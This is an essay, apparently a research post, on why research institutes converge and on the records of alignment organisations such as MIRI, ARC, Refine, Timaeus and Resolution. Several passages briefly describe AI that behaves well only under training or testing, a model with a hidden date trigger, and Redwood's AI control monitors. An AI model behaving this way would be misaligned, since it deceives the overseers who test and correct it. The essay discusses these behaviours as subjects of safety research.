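The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the best-known explanation of why organisations in the same line of work grow alike. *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) distinguishes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organisation depends on, such as a funder or a regulator. Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and take them from one employer to the next.

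One of their examples was WNET, a public television station in New York with many small, autonomous departments. Harrison (2024) writes in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that the Reagan administration cut the station's government funding, and WNET had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure, which would make the station seem modern, and it came to look like any other broadcaster.

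DiMaggio and Powell linked this process to dependence on a few sources of money, ambiguous goals and uncertain technology. Alignment has one dominant funder, at least three meanings of its central term, and no agreed way to tell which methods will work on more capable systems. If they were right, alignment's new institutes will be unusually prone to copying other organizations.

Samuel Arbesman, a scientist at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, keeps a list of new kinds of research organisation. In *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?* (2026), he finds many of them almost interchangeable in structure and thinks the staff are a large part of the reason. People who join an unusual institute know that it may fail or may not suit them, and that their next employer will probably be a university. So they keep publishing in the usual journals and avoid projects that would look odd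 to a hiring committee. Arbesman calls this the "shadow of the future", a term he takes from the researchers Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu.

Investors can have a similar effect. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Interval Research in the 1990s for open-ended work. Within a few years he was asking for "less R and more D", and by 2000 the laboratory had closed. The tax code matters too, because founders have to choose early on between a charity and a company, which affects whom they can ask for money.

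Arbesman suggests hiring people who don't plan to return to universities. He also wants donors to give money to interesting teams "and then walk away". The second suggestion deals only with pressure from donors, so it would not have stopped Janelia's drift towards convention, which came partly from its scientists' concern about their next jobs.

His essay is about how institutes are structured, and it gives examples rather than a count. An institute with an ordinary structure can still do unusual research. The Perimeter Institute has faculty and postdocs, much like a university department, but it hired specialists in quantum foundations when few departments would. Monoculture depends more on whether an institute also copies the field's idea of a good researcher and a good project.

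### Where new researchers come from

Hiring can become concentrated without anyone planning it, as it has at American universities. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 universities from 2011 to 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at about 20 per cent of the universities, and eight universities had trained a fifth of them. The size of a university's faculty did not explain the pattern. Professors who had trained at the universities that produced the fewest professors were also nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in any given year, so the concentration increased after hiring.

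Most professors work somewhere less prestigious than where they trained, so the methods and tastes of a few departments spread to many others. Fewer ideas reach the leading departments from outside. According to *A systematic exclusion induced by institutional ranking in engineering faculty hiring*, the top 20 American engineering schools hired on average 74 per cent of their faculty from the same 20 schools.

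This need not be unfair, as Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in the title of *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*. The strongest students may go to the best-known universities. But fair selection can also narrow a field, because able people who trained together have often learned the same methods. The first director of Rockefeller's institute avoided this by hiring from abroad, though he did so partly because senior American professors would not come.

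In alignment, a short research fellowship serves some of the same purposes as a doctorate. A newcomer spends a few months on a project with an established researcher, who usually has a large say in choosing both the newcomer and the project. MATS runs the best-known programme. In 2026, the expected number of graduates from such fellowships was three or four times the number of technical staff in the earlier count of AI safety organisations. Many of these graduates will not find jobs in the field, but even a minority could change its composition within a few years.

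The choice of mentors therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, 100 researchers were divided 70, 10, 10 and 10 among four agendas, giving an effective number of 1.9. Suppose that fellowships add another 100 people, who all stay with their mentors' agendas. If mentors' places follow the same proportions as the field, the effective number remains 1.9. If the organisers offer 25 places in each agenda, it rises to 3.1. But the three small agendas have only ten researchers each, so each researcher in them would have to take on two or three newcomers at once.

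Most former MATS participants work in the field, by the programme's own count, but that count doesn't show whether they kept their mentors' agendas, moved to more popular ones or started their own. A fellowship could track this by publishing the number of places in each agenda, then recording what its alumni were working on three years later and who employed them. This matters to an institute that recruits mainly from fellowships, because it may be hiring people already trained in the dominant agendas.

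### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how reviewers judge proposals by running an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals on a hormone-related disease and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, giving 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, applicants did not know who reviewed them, and reviewers did not know about one another.

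In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores were about one point out of ten lower for the closest pairs of reviewer and proposal than for the most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the closeness itself must have caused the difference. The researchers think experts notice more faults in work close to their own.

They also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of standard subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, while a little novelty raised scores.

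The novelty result is weaker than the expertise result. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the applicants' publications, the subject and the proposal's format. They had the necessary data for only 689 pairs. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Boudreau and colleagues also accept that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

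Reviewers of American government grants seem to do the opposite and favour their own subjects. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. She judged the quality of both successful and rejected proposals by the papers that came from the preliminary research, which applicants often publish even if they get no grant.

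Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member whose work was related to the applicant's raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3 per cent, but also made the committee more than 50 per cent more sensitive to the quality of the proposal. Li concluded that the benefit of these members' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding reviewers with closely related work would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent.

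The two studies may differ because NIH reviewers know whose work they are reading. Someone who spots more faults in familiar research may still want a respected colleague to get the money. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) offers some support for this. More expert reviewers were harsher, as in the medical school, but the seniority of reviewer and applicant could alter the pattern, which suggests that social networks had some influence.

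Li's conclusion is hard to apply to an institute that exists to widen a field. She measured quality by citations, which popular subjects attract more easily, and she gave no value to variety in her calculation. A bias towards familiar subjects does more harm to such an institute than it did to the NIH. The experts' knowledge is still useful, so the institute might ask them what is wrong with a proposal but let someone else decide whether to fund it.

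Using good judges also reduces their research output. In Italy, candidates for promotion must first pass a national committee whose members are drawn by lot from professors who volunteer. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, compared committees that happened to get stronger researchers with those that did not. The stronger committees passed fewer people, and those they passed went on to do better. Colleagues who sat with a top researcher wrote longer reports, and the first such person on a committee may have helped more than later ones did. But serving reduced a professor's publications by a total of about a fifth of a normal year's output, and the best researchers were the least willing to serve again. Alignment has few experienced leaders, so an institute should probably ask only one of them to join each panel.

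### Agreement, champions, lotteries and directors

Most funders look for agreement among reviewers. The table shows how this rule treats three invented proposals when five reviewers judge independently:

| Proposal | Chance that any one reviewer backs it | All five back it | At least three do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and conventional | 70% | 17% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Good but unusual | 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |
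| Weak | 5% | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 23% |

A majority rule excludes nearly all weak proposals, but it also excludes 94 per cent of the good unusual ones. Real peer review is partly similar. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviewed 52 experiments and concluded that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. According to *Editors’ Introduction* (Heinze and Muench, 2016), public research has come to depend more on peer-reviewed grants, which tend to favour mainstream projects, and this has probably deepened existing lines of work while holding back new ones.

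Under a champion rule, one enthusiastic reviewer is enough to get a proposal funded. The good unusual proposal's chance of funding rises from 6 to 67 per cent, but weak proposals benefit too. If an institute receives ten good unusual proposals and 100 weak ones, it can expect to fund about seven of the good ones and 23 of the weak ones. It can limit the number of weak proposals it funds by giving each reviewer only one champion's vote a year, so that reviewers use it carefully.

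DARPA, the American defence research agency, is the most famous example of trusting individual judgement. Its programme managers have wide freedom to choose projects, and one of its programmes produced the forerunner of the internet. However, its failures are less well known than its successes, and it also had a rich military customer for its results, which an institute for theoretical research usually lacks. Coefficient Giving currently uses a milder version of the same idea, in which a grant typically needs one approval besides the investigator's. But letting individuals champion proposals adds variety only if those individuals have different views, because five reviewers who share a research agenda will champion the same sort of proposal.

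In a partial lottery, reviewers only remove clearly deficient proposals, and a random draw decides among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some exploratory grants this way in 2013. The case for a lottery depends on how well reviewers can rank the proposals that pass, and the evidence on this is disputed. A 2015 analysis in *Science* found that the NIH grants with the best review scores led to the most citations. Researchers who reanalyzed those 102,740 grants, made between 1980 and 2008, think the system is flawed and would prefer review followed by a lottery, Lab Manager reports. They point out that when only the top tenth of proposals get money, a single objection can keep a proposal from being funded.

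In a passage that Nintil quotes, the *Science* researchers argue that their result counts against the idea that reviewers fail to reward risky, influential projects. But they studied only funded NIH grants, so they could not directly check whether the NIH rejects promising projects.

If reviewers can rank good proposals even slightly, a lottery wastes that knowledge. It also can't fund an approach that nobody applies to pursue. If 100 proposals pass the filter, ten of them on neglected agendas, and there is money for 20, the lottery will fund two of the ten on average, and about one time in ten it will fund none. Drawing separately within each agenda would fix the number funded from each in advance, but whoever defines the agendas would regain some of the power that the lottery removed. If reviewers dislike the most novel proposals, as they may have done at the medical school, those proposals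 could fail at the filter.

The remaining option is to choose a person and let them choose the projects. Germany's Max Planck Society calls this the Harnack principle, after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of its predecessor. It appoints outstanding scientists as directors and lets them choose their subjects and staff. A director who chooses a neglected approach brings several researchers to it at once, which is the advantage Kitcher saw in local autocracy. Resolution plans to give its research directors similar freedom.

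Support for this rule comes more from the history of successful institutes than from trials. *Key attributes of successful research institutes* (Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann, 2023) notes that outside reviews of Max Planck institutes and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology can focus on individual groups. This makes it clear who is responsible for the results, but gives groups no particular reason to work together. Reviewing a whole programme encourages cooperation, and it suited the Sanger Institute's work on the human genome. It may be a disadvantage for an institute that wants several competing approaches, because it gives groups a reason to converge on one common goal.

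Appointing the wrong person as a strong director affects everyone below. Outsiders may also hesitate to challenge a director who becomes the field's leading figure, as they did in the subfields that opened up after a star scientist's death. Hollingsworth found fewer major discoveries where research was centrally controlled. An institute can reduce the risks of a bad appointment and a dominant figure by appointing several directors with different assumptions and giving none of them authority over the others. Someone must still appoint them, and a board of leading researchers from the dominant agendas may choose people who disagree only about details.

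### How long should a post last?

Permanent posts are the most direct way to reduce researchers' worries about their future careers. In the survey of professors mentioned earlier, longer hypothetical grants increased willingness to take risks only among those with tenure. Perimeter's permanent faculty could keep supporting students in unfashionable subjects whatever other universities thought of them.

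The drawback of tenure is that the first hires determine the institute's directions for a generation. If an institute has 20 permanent posts and people stay for 30 years, a post becomes free about once every 18 months. With ten-year terms, two become free every year. If an institute hires quickly from the people its founders know, tenure makes the effects of that choice last much longer. An approach that looked neglected in the institute's first year may be crowded or abandoned by its fifteenth.

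Fixed terms, such as Janelia's, let an institute correct such mistakes, but they also make researchers worry again about what their next employer will want. In the Kellogg account of her work, Li describes a related effect on applicants, in which a scientist who expects funders to be biased against her field may put less effort into good research. An institute with fixed terms can reduce some of the worry about the next job by funding a long search for it, but it can't make other employers want the work.

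A whole project or institute can have a closing date. Focused research organisations, which Arbesman considers one of the few really new forms, combine features of a start-up and a laboratory. They typically have five to seven years to complete something specific, such as a tool or a dataset, and then disband or become something larger. Staff know from the start when the work will end, and the funder doesn't have to keep funding a failed project to protect anyone's career.

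A closing date is a poor fit for a theory that may need decades. Everyone starts looking for work at the same time, and if no other employer wants the approach, the people trained in it scatter. The approach would then be hard to revive, even if the dominant one later failed. An institute can avoid this by setting a closing date for the subject but keeping the researchers and paying them while they retrain. Some will refuse to change subjects, and a few of them may be right to refuse.

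## What have alignment's own new institutes achieved?

Few of alignment's own institutes are old enough for tenure to have caused problems. Five of the eight organisations below began in the past four years. Of the three older ones, one has given up alignment research, one closed after training one group, and one is growing again under its founder.

| Organisation | Began | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
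| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Campaigns for a halt to AI development |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Hiring |
| Refine | 2022 | Closed |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Part of Resolution |
| LawZero | June 2025 | Developing Scientist AI |
| Resolution | June 2026 | Hiring |
| Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) | August 2026 | Choosing its working groups |
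| Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) | September 2026 | First research term starts in January 2027 |

### What MIRI left behind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded MIRI, under another name, to bring smarter-than-human AI closer. Within three years Yudkowsky saw that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat it as a technical one. Because it had no competitors, MIRI easily passed the test of doing work of its own.

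From 2013 to 2018 MIRI's researchers concentrated on mathematics. One result, logical induction, describes how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not had time to prove. For example, before calculating a distant digit of pi, it should assign each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10 per cent. Work on corrigibility asks how to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, even when this would interfere with its goals. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists both among the products of MIRI and researchers close to it. It also lists *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which warns that training could produce a system that has its own goals and might behave well only to get through training.

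MIRI's warnings seem to have spread further than its mathematics. Many researchers now study whether models behave well only because they expect a test, but no frontier lab is known to train its models with logical induction. MIRI also helped create the field. Yudkowsky's essays led to LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers still publish, and the institute ran workshops and paid for study groups around the world. An alignment field would surely have emerged eventually in response to capable language models, but without MIRI it would probably have started later.

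In 2017 MIRI's leaders began to worry that powerful AI might come fairly soon, and they added more practical engineering research to the institute's mathematical work. By 2020 they doubted that either would succeed in time. MIRI now says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and it works on public persuasion and international agreements. It dropped its slow mathematical approach because it expected powerful AI soon, though nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong.

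Resolution has since hired five researchers to continue agent foundations, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. They consider slowing the race to superintelligence a higher priority than technical research, including their own. They also worried that Resolution's plans to automate research might make AI more capable in general, and they don't want their joining to count as an endorsement of its other work. By hiring people who disagree with it this openly, Resolution has at least avoided one common cause of narrowness.

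### ARC's bet on explanations

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, previously led alignment at OpenAI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits him with inventing training from human feedback there, though Irving and others also helped develop it. ARC became known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, if a thief steals jewels and tampers with the security camera, a model might know that the jewels are gone but describe only the camera's picture, which still shows them in place.

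ARC now wants to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. If a model solves 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, for example, ARC wants to calculate that figure from the model's weights, without running it on the problems. This would be most useful for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a million tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, which no amount of ordinary testing today would reveal.

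In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, and he hopes a similar search could find explanations.

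David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, examines this hope in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some of the facts a network learns follow from a simpler rule, such as that apples and pears both fall. It has to memorise others, such as which surname follows "Barack". A search for explanations has to tell the two kinds apart, and nobody has a method for that. But ordinary training somehow manages a similar choice, which is a reason to think the problem has a solution.

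ARC's results so far concern very small or artificial networks. Hilton's team tested its methods on language models with one to four layers. More recently, ARC has developed estimates for networks with random weights. These estimates can compete with running the network many times, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve them. Frontier models are much larger and have learned their weights from real data.

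Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its staff's work obsolete. He still thinks it is a good bet because of how other methods might fail. He says most current alignment research tries to shape what models learn, prevent them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He puts the chance that existing methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and expects related methods to fail together.

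If that breakdown has a 25 per cent chance of happening, a backup with a 10 per cent chance of working when it does would rescue the field 2.5 times in a hundred. Another method that fails in the same circumstances would add nothing, even if it looks quite promising by itself. ARC is therefore close to approach C in the earlier example, which was less promising than its rivals but did not share their weakness. Christiano also expects that, if ARC's bet fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is sooner than a funder could expect an answer from most slow approaches.

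Other researchers have taken up ARC's questions more than its answers. Recent work from an Anthropic fellowship still uses eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that people can't easily supervise. METR began as a team at ARC. But the Shallow Review has only five entries on explanations of the kind ARC wants. Christiano has joined OpenAI's board, which may help ARC's ideas reach a lab. But it also gives the head of an independent institute a duty to a company whose methods he may need to criticise.

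### Why Refine produced no new agendas

Refine, a training programme, was the most direct attempt to make alignment less narrow. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI company in London, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes small grants. Other training programmes placed newcomers with established researchers. Shimi thought this taught them to see the problem as their mentors did, which made a very different approach harder to find. He also thought that newcomers wrongly believed they had to master machine learning, advanced mathematics and all the earlier literature, and that those who worked alone got almost no feedback.

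Shimi's answer was a three-month programme, from August to October 2022, for people who wanted to develop their own agendas. It covered their travel and housing and paid them a stipend. The five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment difficult. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the weaknesses with Shimi, wrote the ideas up, and either developed them or started again. Shimi did not make them work on his own ideas. Four participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

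Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) gives Shimi's verdict on the programme a few weeks after it ended. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research. Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing radically different agendas. The participants had published about 25 posts on a specialist forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

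Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, and many people in alignment already came from those communities. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist without a special effort. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who could generate ideas, change their minds and tolerate the strain of independent work, and that the teaching should have covered existing approaches and their flaws earlier.

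He later doubted the goal as well, writing that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. Conjecture planned no second group, partly because Shimi wanted to work on that question himself and partly because MATS was training researchers well. But MATS used the kind of mentoring he had set out to avoid.

The design had other weaknesses that Shimi doesn't stress. Each participant was looking for a separate idea, so none had colleagues to help develop what they found. In Kitcher's second model, a lone researcher achieves only a small part of an approach's potential. Established alignment researchers had also agreed to judge the results, which gave participants a reason to produce something those researchers would recognise. A few weeks is also very early for a verdict, given that HHMI's biologists took four or five years to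 pull ahead of the comparison group.

### Timaeus and a theory from mathematics

Timaeus started a year after Refine with a mathematical theory that already existed but that few alignment researchers used. The statistician Sumio Watanabe had developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. For a learner that follows Bayes's rule, each kind of solution has a cost after *n* training examples of roughly

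$$F(n) \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here *L* is the solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. The learner favours the solution that gives the formula its lowest value. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 60. The simple solution gives the lower value until about 54,500 examples. After that, its extra errors outweigh its simplicity, and the learner switches to the complicated one.

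If real networks do something similar, a model's behaviour could change suddenly during training, and researchers might learn when to intervene. Companies don't train networks by Bayes's rule, so the formula is only a guide. Even a perfect version would not show which behaviour people should want. Resolution acknowledges this, comparing the theory to finding the knobs without knowing how to set them.

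Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead the research. Resolution, which Timaeus's leaders helped to found, describes the research as one of the few agendas that connect pure theory with practical uses in models with billions of weights. Such models are much larger than those in ARC's experiments, but much smaller than frontier models, which Christiano says have trillions of weights.

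There is some evidence that others have taken up the subject. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* makes learning theory a research area of the Alignment Project, including the question of how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. This invited academics to work on neglected questions with government money. But the officials who ran the project later joined forces with Timaeus, so their choice is not a fully independent endorsement. Learning theory is also much broader than the part Timaeus promoted.

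Timaeus did better than Refine at establishing an approach, probably because several people worked on one theory for years. It also started with mathematics that already had a literature and experts. Importing an approach from another field may be easier than having newcomers invent one in three months.

### Three institutes that have barely started

LawZero launched with $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's charities, according to The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025). It planned to start with more than 15 researchers working on Scientist AI, which Bengio wants to use as a guardrail for AI agents. Resolution has since listed this neglected idea among the subjects it wants to study or share with other groups. That is encouraging for the field test, but eighteen months is too short to expect companies to have adopted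 a new kind of system.

Researchers at RESI will define safety exactly, as cryptographers did for encryption. They will also study composition, or whether two safe parts are still safe when combined, and will try to prove that some goals are impossible. Such a proof could stop other people from wasting years on a hopeless method.

Cryptographers can define security by what an attacker can compute, but a definition of harm from a superintelligent system may have to mention people, institutions and values, which are much harder to put in a theorem. RESI's founders know that it needs other disciplines, including economics and law. They had not yet announced the topics and leaders of their working groups, so there was little to test. Donations to RESI go through its host, a charity called the Edward Charles Foundation.

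MAISI is also starting from mathematics. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, will be its scientific director. The institute plans seminars and working groups like those of a university mathematics department, but will sometimes skip peer review to publish faster. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. MAISI is not affiliated with any company, although Be Giant had reported in July that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI.

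Together with ARC and Resolution, these institutes could soon make mathematical theory much less neglected. They use different methods but will often want to recruit the same few people. A sixth theoretical institute would add less variety than the first one did, and an institute for sociologists or political scientists might now add more.

### The case for one large organisation

Resolution is the largest of these bets. Its founders are Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI's alignment team. They launched it as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they were renaming it because a friend's new company had the same name. They want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

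Resolution's founders want good reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone builds it. One such reason would be a proof that a training method becomes safe given enough time and data. Mathematicians have proved results like this for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. Its researchers plan to prove results under simplified assumptions, then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

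They give several reasons for doing this in one place. Different agendas may fill one another's gaps. Game theorists might prove that two models in a debate do best by being honest, but the proof is useless if training never leads the models to play that way. A learning theorist could study whether it does. Frequent contact would also speed up such exchanges. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months have time for six exchanges, while colleagues who meet weekly have about 150.

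The other reasons concern cost. Labs may refuse to share their best models with groups that can't protect them, and one organisation can spread the expense of security and research software over many projects. A single organisation is also easier to fund. Resolution says its $160 million grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The $108 million that is firmly committed would come to $1.35 million a person even with 80 staff, so much of the money is presumably for computing or for later years.

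The argument about cost is convincing for research that needs frontier models, but the argument about contact is weaker. The founders' main example is that ideas from Timaeus and UK AISI complemented each other, but the two groups discovered this while they were separate. In Zollman's model, close contact also has a disadvantage when evidence is scarce, because early bad luck with one approach discourages everybody at once. Irving and his colleagues think that seeing an obstacle in one area will help people in the others, but that depends on the obstacle being real.

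Their safeguard is a federation in which the research directors run their own teams but all report to Irving. This should usually let a director pursue an approach that is unpopular with colleagues, but it may not when money is short and Irving has to choose what to fund. The whole portfolio also depends heavily on automating research, so all the approaches could fall short if automation does.

### Whose researchers?

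Most of Resolution's first staff were already working on theory, so combining their organisations did not by itself add a new research agenda. Agent foundations gained more clearly, because MIRI had moved to other work. UK AISI lost people who ran the Alignment Project. Their departure may be one reason a second round is now unlikely in 2026, but nobody has shown this.

Resolution's founders admit that it may take experienced researchers from other new groups, and the risk is greater because it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer. The founders don't plan to hire people who still need much supervision, and accept that this could reduce opportunities for the next generation. If senior researchers leave the places that train beginners, the field may have fewer leaders in five years than it otherwise would.

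The proposed remedy includes passing money on to outside research and to tools the whole field uses, and the firm part of Resolution's grant includes a small budget for this regranting. Resolution will also argue for smaller groups when it talks to funders. Regranting could support approaches that none of Resolution's directors likes, but a small institute that accepts the money would depend on both a larger competitor and that competitor's funder.

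The founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that many new organisations were needed because existing ones were rejecting too many capable people. The founder guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable applicants as places. The essay also argues that a failed organisation would do little harm, because its staff would have learned something and could work elsewhere. It proposes paying groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a trial year. At the top rate, Resolution's firm grant would pay for 72 such groups.

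Critics of this idea say that the field lacks good agendas and mentors, not organisations. The essay argues that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group can spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. That is sensible training, but 72 groups extending popular agendas would make the field larger without making it broader. Hoogland's ideas about singular learning theory, one of the essay's own examples, did broaden the field. The Apollo founder would have given at least $500,000 for a year's work on them, and they became part of Timaeus and then of Resolution.

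The two arguments are about different shortages. Small organisations make use of junior people whom nobody else has room for, while a large one makes better use of a few senior people and expensive computing. Timaeus suggests that a small group could test an idea cheaply before a larger organisation helps it to grow.

### Have nonprofits changed what frontier labs do?

Resolution's launch post says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Resolution has an interest in this claim because it proposes to be the first, but the claim seems right. MIRI's mathematics is not part of ordinary training, ARC's estimates work on small or artificial networks, and Timaeus was still trying to extend its work to the largest models when it merged.

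Theorists have probably influenced which dangers the labs look for. A lab that tests whether a model is pretending to be aligned is using an idea that MIRI and researchers close to it did much to develop. This has changed how labs test models, but not how networks learn.

The claim also leaves out nonprofits that do practical work, and one of them, Redwood Research, is a strong counterexample. Redwood pioneered AI control, which was absent from the labs' papers up to mid-2024 but has since entered Google DeepMind's safety plan. Preventing harmful behaviour is now one of Christiano's three main kinds of alignment research. Labs would have wanted such safeguards anyway once their models could act as agents, but Redwood worked on the problem early, and the timing fits the field test better than anything else in this section.

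Redwood's methods had an advantage over theory because a lab could add a monitor to an existing model without changing its training. Behavioural economists had a similar advantage when they used data that other economists already trusted. A theoretical institute that wants to influence labs may need a first result that fits with what labs already do, even if its main agenda is much more ambitious.

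Defenders of the labs can reply that the labs started much of alignment research. Debate and training from human feedback both came largely from people at OpenAI and DeepMind. The labs had the models, engineers and computing power to try these ideas, and they trained many of the people who now run institutes. Christiano, Irving and RESI's Kalai, for example, all worked at OpenAI.

This is a good argument against treating independence as the only source of new ideas, but a weaker one for leaving the work to labs, because a lab can start an agenda and later lose the people behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of human-level AI there and only about 16 remained. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of the teams, resigned saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both accounts are two years old and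 come from people who left, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* compared five companies and put safety teams at under 5 per cent of staff in the company with the largest share and under 1 per cent in the one with the smallest.

Debate shows how labs and institutes can depend on each other. Irving helped develop it at a lab, continued the work in government and has now taken it to a nonprofit. If it succeeds, the lab where it began and the institute that kept working on it will both deserve credit.

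### Do AI research assistants widen the search?

Several of the new institutes expect AI to do much of their research. This could help small groups most, because they have more ideas than staff. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced an experiment in automating such research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods without step-by-step instructions. The agents studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

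The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student a method closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{student's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}$$

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80, a score of 0.5 means the student reaches 70. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the study, reports that human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Timaeus's starting funds of $143,000 would pay for almost eight such experiments.

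However, the agents tended to have the same ideas unless they were given different starting directions. Claw Times describes how the researchers sorted the agents' methods into eleven families and tracked how evenly the work was spread across them. Nine agents given the same general instructions quickly converged on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team that scored 0.97, whose agents each got a different starting direction, kept exploring different methods and did substantially better than the uniform team.

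This is the best direct evidence that AI assistants can create a monoculture and that a manager can prevent one with little effort. But it covers only one problem and one family of models. The winning method also brought no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's commercial models, so a high score on small models was a poor predictor of practical value.

A later experiment suggests that human guidance is less important. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, chose a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tested it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained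 for. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

The two findings are compatible. In the earlier experiment, agents benefited from having different starting points, and it may not matter much whether a person or a program chose them. An institute could therefore deliberately create variety, for example by having each agent start from a different assumption. But somebody still has to think of the assumptions, and an AI model trained on the existing literature may share the field's blind spots.

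Separate institutes that use the same AI model could also become more alike without talking to one another. Suppose ten small groups of equal size each have their own agenda, so the effective number of agendas is 10. If each group spends half its time on one approach that the model recommends to all of them, the effective number falls to 3.6. If the model also triples everyone's output, each original agenda still gets one and a half times as much work as before, even though its share of the total has halved.

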